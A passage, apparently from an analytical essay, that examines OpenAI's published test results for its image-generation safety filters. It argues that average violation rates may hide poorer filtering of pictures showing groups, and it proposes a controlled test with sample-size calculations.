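| Images 2.0, April 2026 | Prompts designed to produce banned pictures, across all policy categories | 3,112 prompts | None | None |
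| Free moderation filter, June 2026 | 13 categories of harmful text | Not stated | None | None |
| Images 2.5, September 2026 | Prompts designed to produce banned pictures, in nine categories | Not stated | None | None |

"None" in the table means that OpenAI hasn't published a result, though it may have run the test. In the 2.5 card, OpenAI mentions separate evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors but doesn't give their results. The documents don't show that the test pictures were mostly of single people. Violence and abuse often involve at least two people, so the tests for those categories probably included some pictures of more than one person.

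All four documents come from OpenAI, so they don't show how Google, xAI or Black Forest Labs (the maker of Flux) test their filters. They also don't cover OpenAI's newest generator, Images 2.6, which came out on 4 November 2026 and has its own card, listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

### The case for checking the finished picture

Developers have a good argument for worrying less about the number of people in a picture, because a filter that checks the finished image can catch the girl in the restaurant with the wine, whatever went wrong inside the generator.

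The Images 2.0 test offers some support for this. OpenAI generated pictures from 3,112 prompts designed to break its policies. An AI grader judged ten times whether each picture broke a policy, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then worked out which violating pictures its prompt check and its image check would each have caught. It repeated the test in thinking mode, where the system reasons and uses tools before it draws. Thinking mode produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

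| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke a policy | 685 | 464 |
| Share the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Pictures that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |

A binding error can turn a harmless request into a picture that breaks the rules, so the most relevant cases are those the prompt check did not flag. In standard mode, the prompt check missed 156 of the violating pictures, and the image check caught 129 of them (83%). In thinking mode, the image check caught 184 of the 242 that the prompt check missed (76%). But these prompts were attempts to get banned pictures, and an innocent request that goes wrong may produce a different kind of picture, so the image check's recall for binding errors could be higher or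 lower.

The two modes also show that an overall rate can hide differences in how well the filters work. Violating pictures that both checks missed made up 0.87% of all pictures in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. But of the pictures that broke a policy, the filters missed 3.9% in standard mode and 12.5% in thinking mode. The overall rates are close because OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so it produces fewer violating pictures. Similarly, if a generator produced fewer violating pictures of groups than of single people, the filter could miss a larger share of the violating group pictures without raising the overall rate.

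The grader may also make mistakes. Ten judgments reduce random mistakes, but they don't help if the grader consistently overlooks small figures or links an object to the wrong person. The test would then count a violating picture as safe, and the filter's miss would go unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2.5 card that its automated labels may contain errors.

### How much a low average can hide

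In the Images 2.5 test, users would have seen an unsafe picture for 1.09% of the prompts with the Sunburst version and 1.41% with the Flare version, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, the baseline. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between either new version and the baseline. All these prompts were attempts to get banned pictures, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

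Even a low rate of unsafe pictures can matter at OpenAI's scale. With 4 billion pictures a week, one unsafe picture in a million would mean 4,000 every week.

The average could also hide a doubled rate for groups. Suppose a tenth of the test prompts asked for several people, and that 2% of those produced an unsafe picture that reached the user, compared with 0.99% of the rest. The overall rate would be

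0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.99% = 1.09%

which is the published figure for Sunburst.

OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts it used for Images 2.5, but the rates fit the 3,112 used in the earlier test, which would mean 34 unsafe pictures for Sunburst, 44 for Flare and 51 for the baseline. The results for individual policies seem to be based on far fewer prompts. Sunburst's 0.52% rate for sexual content fits one unsafe picture from 193 prompts. Its rate for extremism was 0.00%, and the smallest number of prompts that fits all the extremism figures is 39. With no failures in 39 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. We would learn almost nothing from splitting samples this small by the number of people in each picture.

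Rates from different cards aren't safe to compare either. Images 2.0 let through 0.87% in its own card (0.84% in thinking mode) but 1.64% when it was the baseline in a card five months later. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which could come from changes to the grader, the prompts or the safeguards. Comparing group sizes would therefore require using the same test for every size.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the card includes results by estimated age, race and sex. The classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. An average over all the images would have hidden this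 gap. The gap shows that a classifier can do much worse on one part of its test set than on the rest, though it isn't evidence about the effect of the number of people in an image.

The headline figures for the same classifier couldn't have revealed such a gap, because they describe only the pictures it flagged. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Its flags would therefore be about twice as likely to be right (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9). At fal, one of the companies that tried it early, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abusive images. These results are useful, but if the old and new tools both overlook a child in a crowd, the picture doesn't appear in either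 figure.

Outsiders know even less about competing classifiers. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial products that look for previously unknown abuse images. Most of the classifiers that platforms say they buy from others come from Thorn or Google. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the other developers don't publish model cards. If either of the two leading products worked poorly on pictures of several people, many platforms could be affected, and nobody outside the developers could look up the weakness.

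### A test that would answer the question

To measure the effect of group size, a test should change the number of people and keep everything else as similar as possible. It can use an invented rule about people in ordinary clothes, such as "nobody under 18 may hold a red cup", so it doesn't need harmful pictures. Images of child abuse are illegal to possess in most countries, so few researchers could use them anyway.

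The picture that breaks this rule shows the girl holding a red cup and her father holding a blue one, while the permitted picture shows them with the cups swapped. As with the restaurant pictures, the filter can distinguish the two pictures only by detecting who is holding which cup.

Each scene would have versions with one, two, four and eight people. Every version should include exactly one child, because several children would give a filter more chances to detect one. The other people would be adults with blue cups, except for the father in the permitted picture, who would hold the red one. In the one-person version, the girl would have either a red cup or a blue one.

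Comparing one person with two shows how much harder the task becomes when the filter has to match cups to people. The versions with two, four and eight people all require that matching, so comparing them shows the effect of a larger group.

Faces usually get smaller as a group grows, which could make the filter perform worse even if the number of people had no effect of its own. To separate these two causes, half the scenes could use a wider picture for larger groups, so that the girl's face always covers the same number of pixels. The other half would let her face shrink as in a normal photograph. If the filter did worse on large groups only in the second half, the likely cause would be small faces. Her position should also vary, so that she isn't always in the middle of small groups and at the edge of large ones.

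The first stage would test the filter alone, on pictures whose contents people had already checked. The filter should also identify the person who broke the rule in each picture it flags. If it flags the right picture but identifies the wrong person, it would pass only the first part. Scoring the two parts separately would show whether the filter flagged pictures for the right reason or by chance.

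The second stage would test the whole system with permitted requests, such as a girl with a blue cup beside her father with a red one. Some of the pictures will break the rule because the generator swapped the cups. For each group size, the developer would report how often that happened, how many of those pictures the filter caught, and how many reached the user. The standard and thinking modes of Images 2.0 show why all three numbers are necessary.

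Only the developer can add a rule about cups to a commercial system's filter, though outsiders could run the first stage on any model that accepts a written policy. The test would measure how well the filter links objects to people, but a filter with years of training on sexual or violent content may be better at recognising that content in a crowd than at spotting a red cup. Developers would therefore still need to sort their results on real policy violations by the number of people in each picture.

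### How many pictures it would take

Suppose the share of unsafe pictures that reach the user is 1% for one person and 2% for a group. A common standard is to use enough prompts for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists (80% power), with a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none (5% significance). The number of prompts for each group size is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

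where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,313

The four group sizes would therefore need about 9,250 prompts in total. If the developer compares each of the three larger sizes with the one-person group, there are three chances of a false result. Allowing for this by dividing the 5% threshold by three raises the number to about 3,100 prompts per group size, nearly as many as OpenAI used for its whole Images 2.0 test.

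Labelling OpenAI's existing prompts by the number of people wouldn't be enough. Even if the 3,112 prompts were split evenly among the four group sizes, each size would have only 778. A test of that size would detect a rise from 1% to 2% only about 37% of the time, though it would have a good chance of detecting a rise to 3%.

Testing the filter alone takes far fewer pictures, because every picture in a recall test breaks the rule. The same formula gives these numbers:

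| What the test measures | Difference to detect | Number for each group size |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures that reach the user | 1% to 2% | 2,313 prompts |
| False positive rate | 2% to 4% | 1,137 permitted pictures |
| Recall | 90% to 85% | 682 violating pictures |
| Recall | 90% to 80% | 196 violating pictures |

A sensible first test for a developer would therefore use about 800 violating pictures, 200 for each group size, which would be enough to show whether the filter's recall falls by ten percentage points on pictures of groups.

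Using the same scenes for every group size could further reduce the number needed. OpenAI compared its models similarly, giving them the same prompts and looking at those where the outcomes differed. In the best case, every scene that fails with one person also fails with a group, and about 780 scenes would be enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. If failures with one person don't predict failures with a group, the number stays near 2,300. Making several pictures from each prompt provides less information than making the same number from different prompts, because pictures from the same prompt tend to fail together.

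Checking the pictures for the larger test would take longer than generating them. OpenAI says the fastest version of Images 2.6 can make a low-quality picture in six seconds, so generating 9,250 of them one after another would take about 15 hours. People would have to check the pictures the filter passed as well as the ones it flagged, and three judges per picture would mean nearly 28,000 judgments.
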